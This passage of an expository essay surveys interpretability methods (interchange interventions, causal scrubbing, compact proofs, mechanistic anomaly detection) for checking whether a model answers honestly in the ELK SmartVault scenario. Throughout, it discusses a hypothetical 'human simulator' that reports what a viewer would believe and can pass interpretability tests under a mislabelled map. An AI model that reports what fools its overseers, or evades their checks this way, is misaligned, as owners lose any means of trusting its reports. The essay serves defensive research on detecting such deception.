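| $W$ only | Gone | Present |
| $S$ only | Present | Gone |
| $W$ and $S$ | Gone | Gone |

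People understand both clips, and both reporters describe them correctly. But swapping only $W$ leaves $W$ gone and $S$ present, which otherwise happens only when someone has fooled the viewer.

As before, the researcher has to locate both states and change one while holding the other fixed. After replacing $W$, the researcher has to restore $S$ to its value on the quiet night, since otherwise a simulator would change its answer too. The researcher also has to know the values of $W$ and $S$ on these clips, but for clips this plain it is fairly safe to assume that both match the facts.

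A middling score can be misleading. Suppose the network is really a simulator, and the researcher knows where both variables are and tests the translator algorithm. The clips are quiet nights and burglaries in equal numbers, paired at random, and the researcher makes equal numbers of the three kinds of swap. In half of the pairs the two clips have the same values, so the swap changes nothing and the outputs match. In the other half they match only when both variables change. The score is

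$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

for an algorithm that is wrong about where the answer comes from. Any score needs comparing with what a wrong algorithm would get on the same swaps.

Distributed alignment search can still mistake $S$ for $W$, because the two always agree on these clips. In a simulator, a search for a state whose replacement changes the answer will find $S$, and the translator algorithm will get a perfect score.

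Also asking the system "What would a viewer think?" makes this mistake less likely. In an honest system, replacing $W$ should change the answer about the diamond but not the answer about the viewer. In a simulator that uses one state for both questions, the two answers change together.

According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers have to work out which alignments to test, and they can miss real causal structure if they test the wrong ones. A low score for the translator therefore doesn't show that the network is dishonest.

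#### Testing for no change

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test. A hypothesis about a network implies which activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers choose replacements at random from those the hypothesis permits and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

If the translator hypothesis is right, the activations for $S$ shouldn't affect the answer to the question about the diamond, so researchers could replace them with activations from any clip. They could replace the activations for $W$ with those from any clip that has the same value of $W$. A translator would go on answering as before, while a simulator's answers would become random because $S$ was now random. An interchange intervention, by contrast, usually changes a variable's value and tests whether the network gives a specific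 new answer. Redwood used scrubbing to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another small model checks whether brackets balance.

### With enough freedom, every algorithm fits

An alignment map can be so flexible that the test always succeeds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

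1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

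If we ignore rounding, the second assumption holds almost surely for a transformer, the usual design for language models, with random weights. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Every input produces different activations, so the map can turn them into coordinates that each identify the input. The input determines every variable of the algorithm, so each variable can be read from whichever coordinate the researcher assigns to it. A swap then mixes coordinates from two inputs, which usually gives a combination that no ordinary input produces. Nothing yet determines which activations that combination should convert back to. The swap succeeds because the proof builds the right answer into the map, by choosing activations from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's output.

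Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, but it affects the SmartVault directly. If the inputs included subtly tampered clips, the fifth assumption would rule out matching a simulator to the translator algorithm, because the two would give different answers on those clips even without any intervention. On clips that people can check, they give the same answers. So if the other assumptions hold, some map lets a simulator pass as a translator in every swap among those clips.

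#### A map that manufactures honesty

Such a map can be simple. In another constructed example, a layer holds three numbers: $q$, which records which question was asked; $u$, which holds the viewer's conclusion; and $z$, which the network ignores. The network answers both questions from $u$, so it is a simulator.

A researcher now chooses a map that reads the layer differently depending on $q$:

| Question | Coordinate labelled $W$ | Coordinate labelled $S$ |
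|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | $u$ | $z$ |
| What would a viewer think? | $z$ | $u$ |

One test swaps values between ordinary clips that come with the same question. Replacing "$W$" changes the answer about the diamond but not the answer about the viewer, exactly as in a translator. Replacing "$S$" does the reverse. The simulator gets a perfect score even though it has no estimate of its own in this layer.

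The map is reversible but not linear, because the role of $u$ depends on $q$. For a given pair of clips, a linear map must change $u$ by the same amount whatever the question, so the two answers change together or not at all. When the clips differ, a linear map agrees with the translator on exactly half of the single-variable swaps.

Linearity is a safeguard here, but it would fail against a slightly different simulator. If the network kept two copies of the viewer's conclusion, one for each question, a linear map could label one of them $W$ and again score 100 per cent on ordinary clips. To catch this, the researcher would need to use clips on which the model's estimate differs from the viewer's, or test for another effect that only $W$ should have, such as its influence on the forecast footage.

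### Language models that had learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses the name using one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

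The non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks. With these maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy before the models were trained. The theorem assumes that the model can do the task, but a model with random weights can't, so these results go further than the theorem. Only the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. When the researchers repeated the test with five other training runs of the largest model, the search failed for one run, perhaps because they hadn't tuned it enough.

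Non-linear maps also removed apparent differences between layers. Another experiment used a small network that takes four vectors and decides whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With linear maps, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used the algorithms' variables there. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network of this kind scored over 80 per cent with the most complex map.

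Flexible maps didn't always succeed. A third algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit it to over 99 per cent on 1,000 training examples, but not on the full set of 1,280,000. The researchers suspect their map was too small to hold the complicated function the proof describes.

#### Networks with a known algorithm

The most useful experiment for someone choosing a map used networks that the researchers had trained to run a particular algorithm. The task checks three pairs of vectors for equality. Call the results $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The output is

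$$(e_1\wedge e_2)\vee(e_2\wedge e_3)\;=\;e_2\wedge(e_1\vee e_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The two sides always agree, but they suggest different algorithms. One has the variables $e_1\wedge e_2$ and $e_2\wedge e_3$, and the other has $e_2$ and $e_1\vee e_3$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network on each, then tested both algorithms on both networks. These are the scores at the layer where training had placed the variables:

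| Network trained to compute | Map | Score for its own algorithm | Score for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(e_1\wedge e_2)\vee(e_2\wedge e_3)$ | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| $e_2\wedge(e_1\vee e_3)$ | Linear | Perfect | About 65% |
| Either | Non-linear | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect or nearly so |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map couldn't tell the algorithms apart. This is good evidence that unrestricted maps lose information, but weaker evidence that linear maps would work on an ordinary network, because the training method put each variable in its own set of neurons, where even the simplest map could find it. The variables might be harder to find in a network that had developed its own way of storing them.

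### Many explanations of one tiny network

Problems can also arise without non-linear maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Finally, they started from just two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Using interchange interventions, they found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for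 each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

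The largest of these counts probably overstate the disagreement. The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the last neuron. The gate is "not $P$" in one and "$Q$ and not $P$" in the other, where $P$ and $Q$ are the values from the previous layer. These gates give different outputs only when $P$ and $Q$ are both false, which never happens when the network runs normally. An intervention that forced both to be false might show which is right. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed a test by intervention.

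Méloux and colleagues also trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, using the same hidden neurons. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond that. They had expected networks with more tasks to use their neurons more efficiently. For honest answering, this is a small reason to test a proposed $W$ against many behaviours at once, including forecasts and answers to different questions.

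Whether an explanation has to be unique is debatable. Méloux and colleagues note that someone with practical aims might accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to control it. The vault's owners could similarly accept not knowing which of 159 groups of neurons carries the diamond's location, but they need every explanation that passes the tests to derive the answer from $W$. If a simulator explanation also passes, the tests haven't provided positive assurance.

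### Which maps should count?

Researchers could respond to the triviality theorem by accepting only certain maps. Measuring accuracy more precisely, which Asiaee works on, wouldn't solve the problem, because the untrained models' perfect scores weren't sampling errors.

Most researchers in this area already use linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. One reason to expect this is that a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can extract a linearly encoded value without further computation. A map that needs eight layers to find $W$ may be computing $W$ itself, even if the network never did.

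Some findings complicate or contradict the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These findings fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a feature can take up several dimensions, but other work found clearly non-linear encodings in recurrent networks. If a model stored its estimate of the diamond non-linearly, a linear map could miss it.

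The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the naming task at around step 3,000 of training. The linear map's score followed the model's performance fairly closely, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis, but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. This kind of linear map has plenty of capacity to do so, with about 500,000 adjustable numbers for a layer of 1,000 activations.

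#### Held-out inputs

Another option is to require the map to work on inputs that weren't used to train it, because a lookup table is no help with an input it doesn't contain. But the choice of held-out inputs matters a great deal. The untrained Pythia models got their perfect scores on sentences that weren't in the map's training data, although the names in those sentences were.

When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on entirely new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, even using complex maps. With the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without assuming anything about how the model stores information. This is the most encouraging of the replies, but the evidence comes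 from a single task.

The equivalent test for the vault would be to train the map on some ways of stealing a diamond and test it on others. This might expose a map that had memorised particular clips. But it would expose a map that used $S$ in place of $W$ only if some of the new thefts fooled the viewer and the researchers knew that the predictor had detected those thefts.

#### A price for complexity

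Researchers could also allow any map but penalise complexity. Sutter and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter model needed simpler maps as it trained, until maps of one or two layers gave perfect scores. Researchers may therefore learn something about the network from the simplest map that works, but it is hard to decide how heavily to penalise complexity. The same argument arose over probes, because a complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. Researchers proposed measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, or penalising the length of the probe's description, but never agreed on a standard.

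Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network avoids having to choose a penalty for complex maps. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score comes from the map and not from what the network learned. This control would have exposed the perfect scores on the naming task. It wouldn't catch a trained simulator with a mislabelled $S$, because the untrained copy contains no viewer's conclusion to find, so the trained network would score higher and the map would pass.

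Preferring simple explanations may not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more node. They suggest following the original theory of causal abstraction more closely, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states. Anyone defending an explanation that leaves something out should have to show that the omission makes no causal difference.

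#### Fixing the map in advance

In the experiment with known algorithms, the researchers chose where the variables would go before training the networks. Stanford AI Lab describes this method, interchange intervention training, as a way to avoid guessing the alignment. Training teaches the network to give the algorithm's output after swaps at the chosen places, so nobody can adjust the map afterwards to suit the result. For the vault, a designer would reserve some neurons for $W$ and others for $S$, then train the system to answer from $W$. But $W$ and $S$ still agree on plain clips, so the neurons reserved for $W$ could end up holding a second copy of the viewer's conclusion.

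With a finished network, researchers could get part of the same benefit by choosing the map without using any answers about the diamond. They would look for $W$ through its effect on the forecast footage, and for $S$ through answers about what viewers think. They would then freeze the map and ask about the diamond. A high score would be much harder to dismiss, because the map couldn't have been tailored to those answers. The result would still depend on whether the state that drives the forecast is the model's estimate of where the diamond is.

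## What happened in networks whose algorithm seemed fully understood?

Small networks trained on arithmetic are the most favourable case for a reference mechanism. Mathematicians know several ways to compute the right answers, researchers can try every possible input, and there is no viewer's opinion to mistake for the facts.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock face, so that modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs. It began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

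Nanda and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse engineered the result. On their account, the network places each number on a circle and adds the two angles. It stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to combine them with trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $w=2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

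$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give 8 + 6 a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

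With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. The network separates them by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the frequencies have equal weights, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets only about 1.4.

The evidence for this account was unusually strong. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum reduced the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The circuit grew steadily during training, well before this growth showed up in test accuracy, which jumped as training removed the memorised answers.

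*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar computation, using the same identities, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### A second way to add

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a similar network can learn a different algorithm. They called the algorithm above the Clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part of the network that sets how much each position draws on the others. When they made attention constant and trained the network to add modulo 59, it learned the other algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

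The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim at 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The network only has to find which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which an ordinary layer can easily compute.

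The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 4 and 10 and of 1 and 7 are both at the centre, although the sums are 2 and 8. The formula for the score reflects this weakness:

$$\text{Pizza score}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock's score for the right answer is always 1. The Pizza's is 0.87 for 8 + 6, 0.5 for 5 + 9 and 0 for 4 + 10, which are opposite each other on the circle. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and score near 0, so the network combines several circles that have different low-scoring pairs.

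Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by measuring how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent, which might have seemed a good fit to someone who had tried only the Clock.

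Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by gradually restoring attention. Some networks in between probably use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones had circular representations by a strict cut-off. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those for future work.

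### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm when described at a coarser level. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, called a coset, and the two sets share only one number.

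This can't work exactly for a prime modulus such as 113, because it has no factors to divide by. But a neuron can still respond to a set of candidates. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron might respond strongly to 20, a little less to 12 and 28, and less still to 4 and 36. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons at another frequency respond to a differently spaced set, and the right answer is the number that gets support from all of them.

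Their theory says that a network needs surprisingly few frequencies. Suppose it uses $m$ random frequencies with equal weights, and we want the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score, with probability at least $\rho$. For modulus $n$, it is enough that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.95$, the right-hand side is about 5.7, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

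McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple waves, and many networks kept perfect accuracy. In deeper transformers, this worked only when they allowed extra waves that depend directly on $a+b$. They originally expected networks to use exact cosets when the modulus has factors, but loosened the hypothesis when networks also learned frequencies that didn't fit. The looser version rules out fewer results, though it still makes predictions that could have been wrong, such as the number of frequencies.

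I think the coarse and finer descriptions can both be right. The coarse one explains why a network can add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. But to predict which pairs will fail first if someone damages the network, you need to know whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. How detailed a reference should be therefore depends on what people want to predict with it.

The SmartVault's owners would care a great deal whether an answer comes from the model's estimate of where the diamond is or from its estimate of what a viewer would think, but they wouldn't care whether a direct translator multiplies values or takes their absolute value. The description "The network combines several clues about the diamond and reports the conclusion" is too coarse, because it also fits a human simulator.

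The choice of coordinates matters as well as the level of detail. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and for some time they seemed to use every frequency, a much messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent mess to analyzing the networks with waves suited to addition. If you write each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base, you can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. In these coordinates, the network uses only a few frequencies to add the exponents. A researcher who fails to find a stated algorithm in a network may therefore have described the network in the wrong coordinates.

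### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 rearrangements of five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. Researchers trained small networks to name the single rearrangement that equals two in a row, then disagreed about how the networks did it.

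In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed a generalisation of the Clock in which the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal entries. With ordinary permutation matrices, that sum counts the objects that end up where they started. It reaches 5 only for the right answer, because only undoing the right answer returns all five objects to their starting places.

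Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts shuffles into a few sets, such as all the shuffles that move an object from seat 1 to seat 5.

Suppose a neuron detects whether two shuffles in a row move the person in seat 1 to seat 5. The five seats have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle contributes the value of the seat to which it moves that person. The second contributes minus the value of the seat whose occupant it sends to seat 5. The contributions cancel only if the two seats are the same, in which case the person ends up in seat 5. Otherwise, the neuron can rule out every answer that puts the person there. (A neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second one with the signs reversed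 to detect those.) With such neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final seats, the network can eliminate every shuffle but one.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with a series of interventions, but they concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple. Two teams had each reported a full algorithm for a network with one hidden layer and a fully known task, but neither had a way to measure how much of the network its explanation left out.

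### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, supplied one. Their idea is to use an explanation to prove that the network is accurate, and then to judge the explanation by the proof. A program $C$ reads the network's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument establishes that for every network $M$ of this type,

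$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

Running the program on a network therefore gives an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

There are two trivial ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. One always gives a bound of zero, which takes no computation and is true but useless. The other tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation is valuable if it greatly reduces the computation a proof needs without lowering the bound too far.

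A better explanation should make the proof shorter because it identifies which differences between inputs don't matter. The proof can then group inputs together and check only the worst case in each group, instead of treating every input as a separate case.

Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number they attend to. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but the researchers had far fewer cases to check because they proved that correct answers on some inputs guarantee correct answers on others. For example, a network that gets certain simpler sequences right, made from 50, 31 and at most one of 7 and 20, must also get 7, 50, 20, 31 right.

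| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The third reduces computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to use the worst case for everything it leaves out.

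That assumption is the method's main weakness. Suppose an explanation simplifies several matrices, each with a small error. The errors mostly don't accumulate in the real network, but unless someone can explain why, the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In one case this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't accumulate, which would be a serious obstacle in large networks.

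*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. An interchange intervention measures only the first.

#### The shuffling networks again

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to examine the dispute about shuffles. They found that both sides had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out precisely how the neurons combine. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had treated the matrix multiplication step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron's two contributions cancel, but many choices of weights would satisfy that condition, including some that would make a network perform badly.

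In Wu and colleagues' own account, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another, as the shuffles move the objects. For one common type of matrix, the points are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network uses one neuron for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all. This explains why the neurons look like parts of matrices and why they sort shuffles into sets, since many shuffles send a given point to the same place. It also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which the earlier work had left as a puzzle. The rarer type needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

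They turned an account into a proof by using the account to build an idealised copy of the network. For each input, they calculated how far the right answer leads in the copy and how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the lead is larger than the difference, the real network must be right on that input.

They tested 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
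|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' account | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did work differently. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Without the proofs, they might have believed that their account covered every network, since all 100 had the properties the two earlier teams had reported.

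An accuracy guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an account. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the rival explanation themselves, and acknowledge that they may have made some unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. A tight guarantee that takes little compute is strong evidence for an account, because the program can't output more than the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. Interventions, by contrast, could seem to support a false account. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, the results still pointed in the same direction.

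Compact proofs provide positive assurance, but a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the right answer for every input. For shuffles, that definition is a table with 14,400 entries. For the diamond in the vault, the owners could write such a table only for scenes on which both reporters are right. They would instead have to prove something about where the answer comes from, and nobody has yet written that property in a form that a program could check.

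### 432 parameters that no one can explain

Knowing a network's task doesn't guarantee that we can explain how the network performs it. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgoZoo* describes attempts to understand three of them, each of which finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

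ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the structure of its weights, without running the network on examples. This is less strict than a proof, because the estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about every error. ARC then counts the bits of surprise that the explanation leaves. For example, a yes-or-no fact about the weights that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

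The smallest of the three networks has ten parameters and compares two numbers. ARC showed that it divides the possible inputs into six regions. It is always right in four regions. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that match to within about one part in 2,000, which implies an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the first four regions took 4, and the two near-matches took 22, for a total of 40. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply that many bits, and considers this network fully understood.

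The next network has 32 parameters, and ARC believes it more or less understands that one too. The third has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. ARC used the same idea to design by hand a network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

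But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, and 11 of the 16 neurons are mostly too densely connected to separate. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. They knew a good algorithm for the task and found pieces of it in the network, but that wasn't enough to explain why the network gets the answers it does.

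### How do language models add?

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics". They found many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued instead that several mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock.

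These accounts may be less opposed than they sound. The neurons in McCracken and colleagues' networks also respond to limited sets of numbers, and only their combination identifies the answer. Someone who listed those neurons one at a time would probably call them a bag of heuristics as well. They form an algorithm because a short rule generates the whole list. Given a neuron's frequency and where its wave peaks, you can predict its response to all 113 numbers, including any you never tested. If the neurons in a language model follow no such rule, an explanation has to describe each one separately.

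This makes it harder to say what adding "as intended" would mean for the model. People who ask for a sum care whether the model will also be right about sums that nobody has checked. Few care whether it carries the 1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described that school method without using it. A rule such as the Clock gives a reason to expect correct answers on unchecked sums, while a set of unrelated heuristics might have gaps anywhere.

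Some combinations of heuristics are guaranteed to give the right answer if each heuristic is accurate enough. For example, Haiku computes 36 + 59 with one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. If the estimate is always off by less than 5 and the last digit is always right, the two paths together determine the correct sum, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Here the rough estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 but 7 away from 85 and 13 away from 105. This would be a usable reference mechanism for addition, even though it looks nothing like a textbook method, because it specifies two quantities and how accurate each must be, and both can be tested.

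Honest answering might also be a collection of heuristics. Depending on the wording or the subject, a model could answer some questions about the vault from its own estimate of what happened, and others from what a viewer would conclude. Neither the translator nor the simulator algorithm would describe such a model. A reference would have to specify which questions the honest path handles, and someone would have to check that no other path answers questions about a theft that people can't see.

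## Can a network's usual mechanism serve as the reference?

Researchers might be able to use a network's usual mechanism as the reference, without having to describe the honest mechanism. They would collect inputs on which they trust the network and find out what normally causes its behaviour there. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, flags a new input if the same behaviour has a different internal cause. The explanation of the usual behaviour could be as large as the network and unreadable to people, provided that a program can use it.

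### The usual reason for a picture of a diamond

Paul Christiano described the idea, developed with Mark Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The vault's designers start with clips where the diamond appears to stay in place and they are sure that it does. For these clips, the predictor forecasts footage with a very specific pattern. The diamond's image covers many pixels, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from frame to frame.

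The designers then look for an explanation, which Christiano calls $\pi$, of this pattern. It must take the weights and the kind of input as given and account for the forecasts from those alone. "Training made the predictor match reality" doesn't qualify, because it describes where the weights came from. The explanation will differ between predictors. One might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. Another might simulate physics, so that the diamond stays on screen because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

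When the predictor forecasts a diamond on a new clip, the designers test whether the explanation $\pi$ still accounts for the forecast. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The atoms in front of the camera have changed, and the picture looks the same only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. If he tampers with the camera instead, it no longer records light from the diamond. Even a replica that is accurate to the last atom doesn't fit the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the robber caused an enormous disturbance and engineered it to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define whatever the robber did as not stealing it.

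This differs from looking for unusual inputs. Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's behaviour on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts a safe-looking diamond. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the factors that make $f$ vary on trusted inputs. A model can process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in a strange way.

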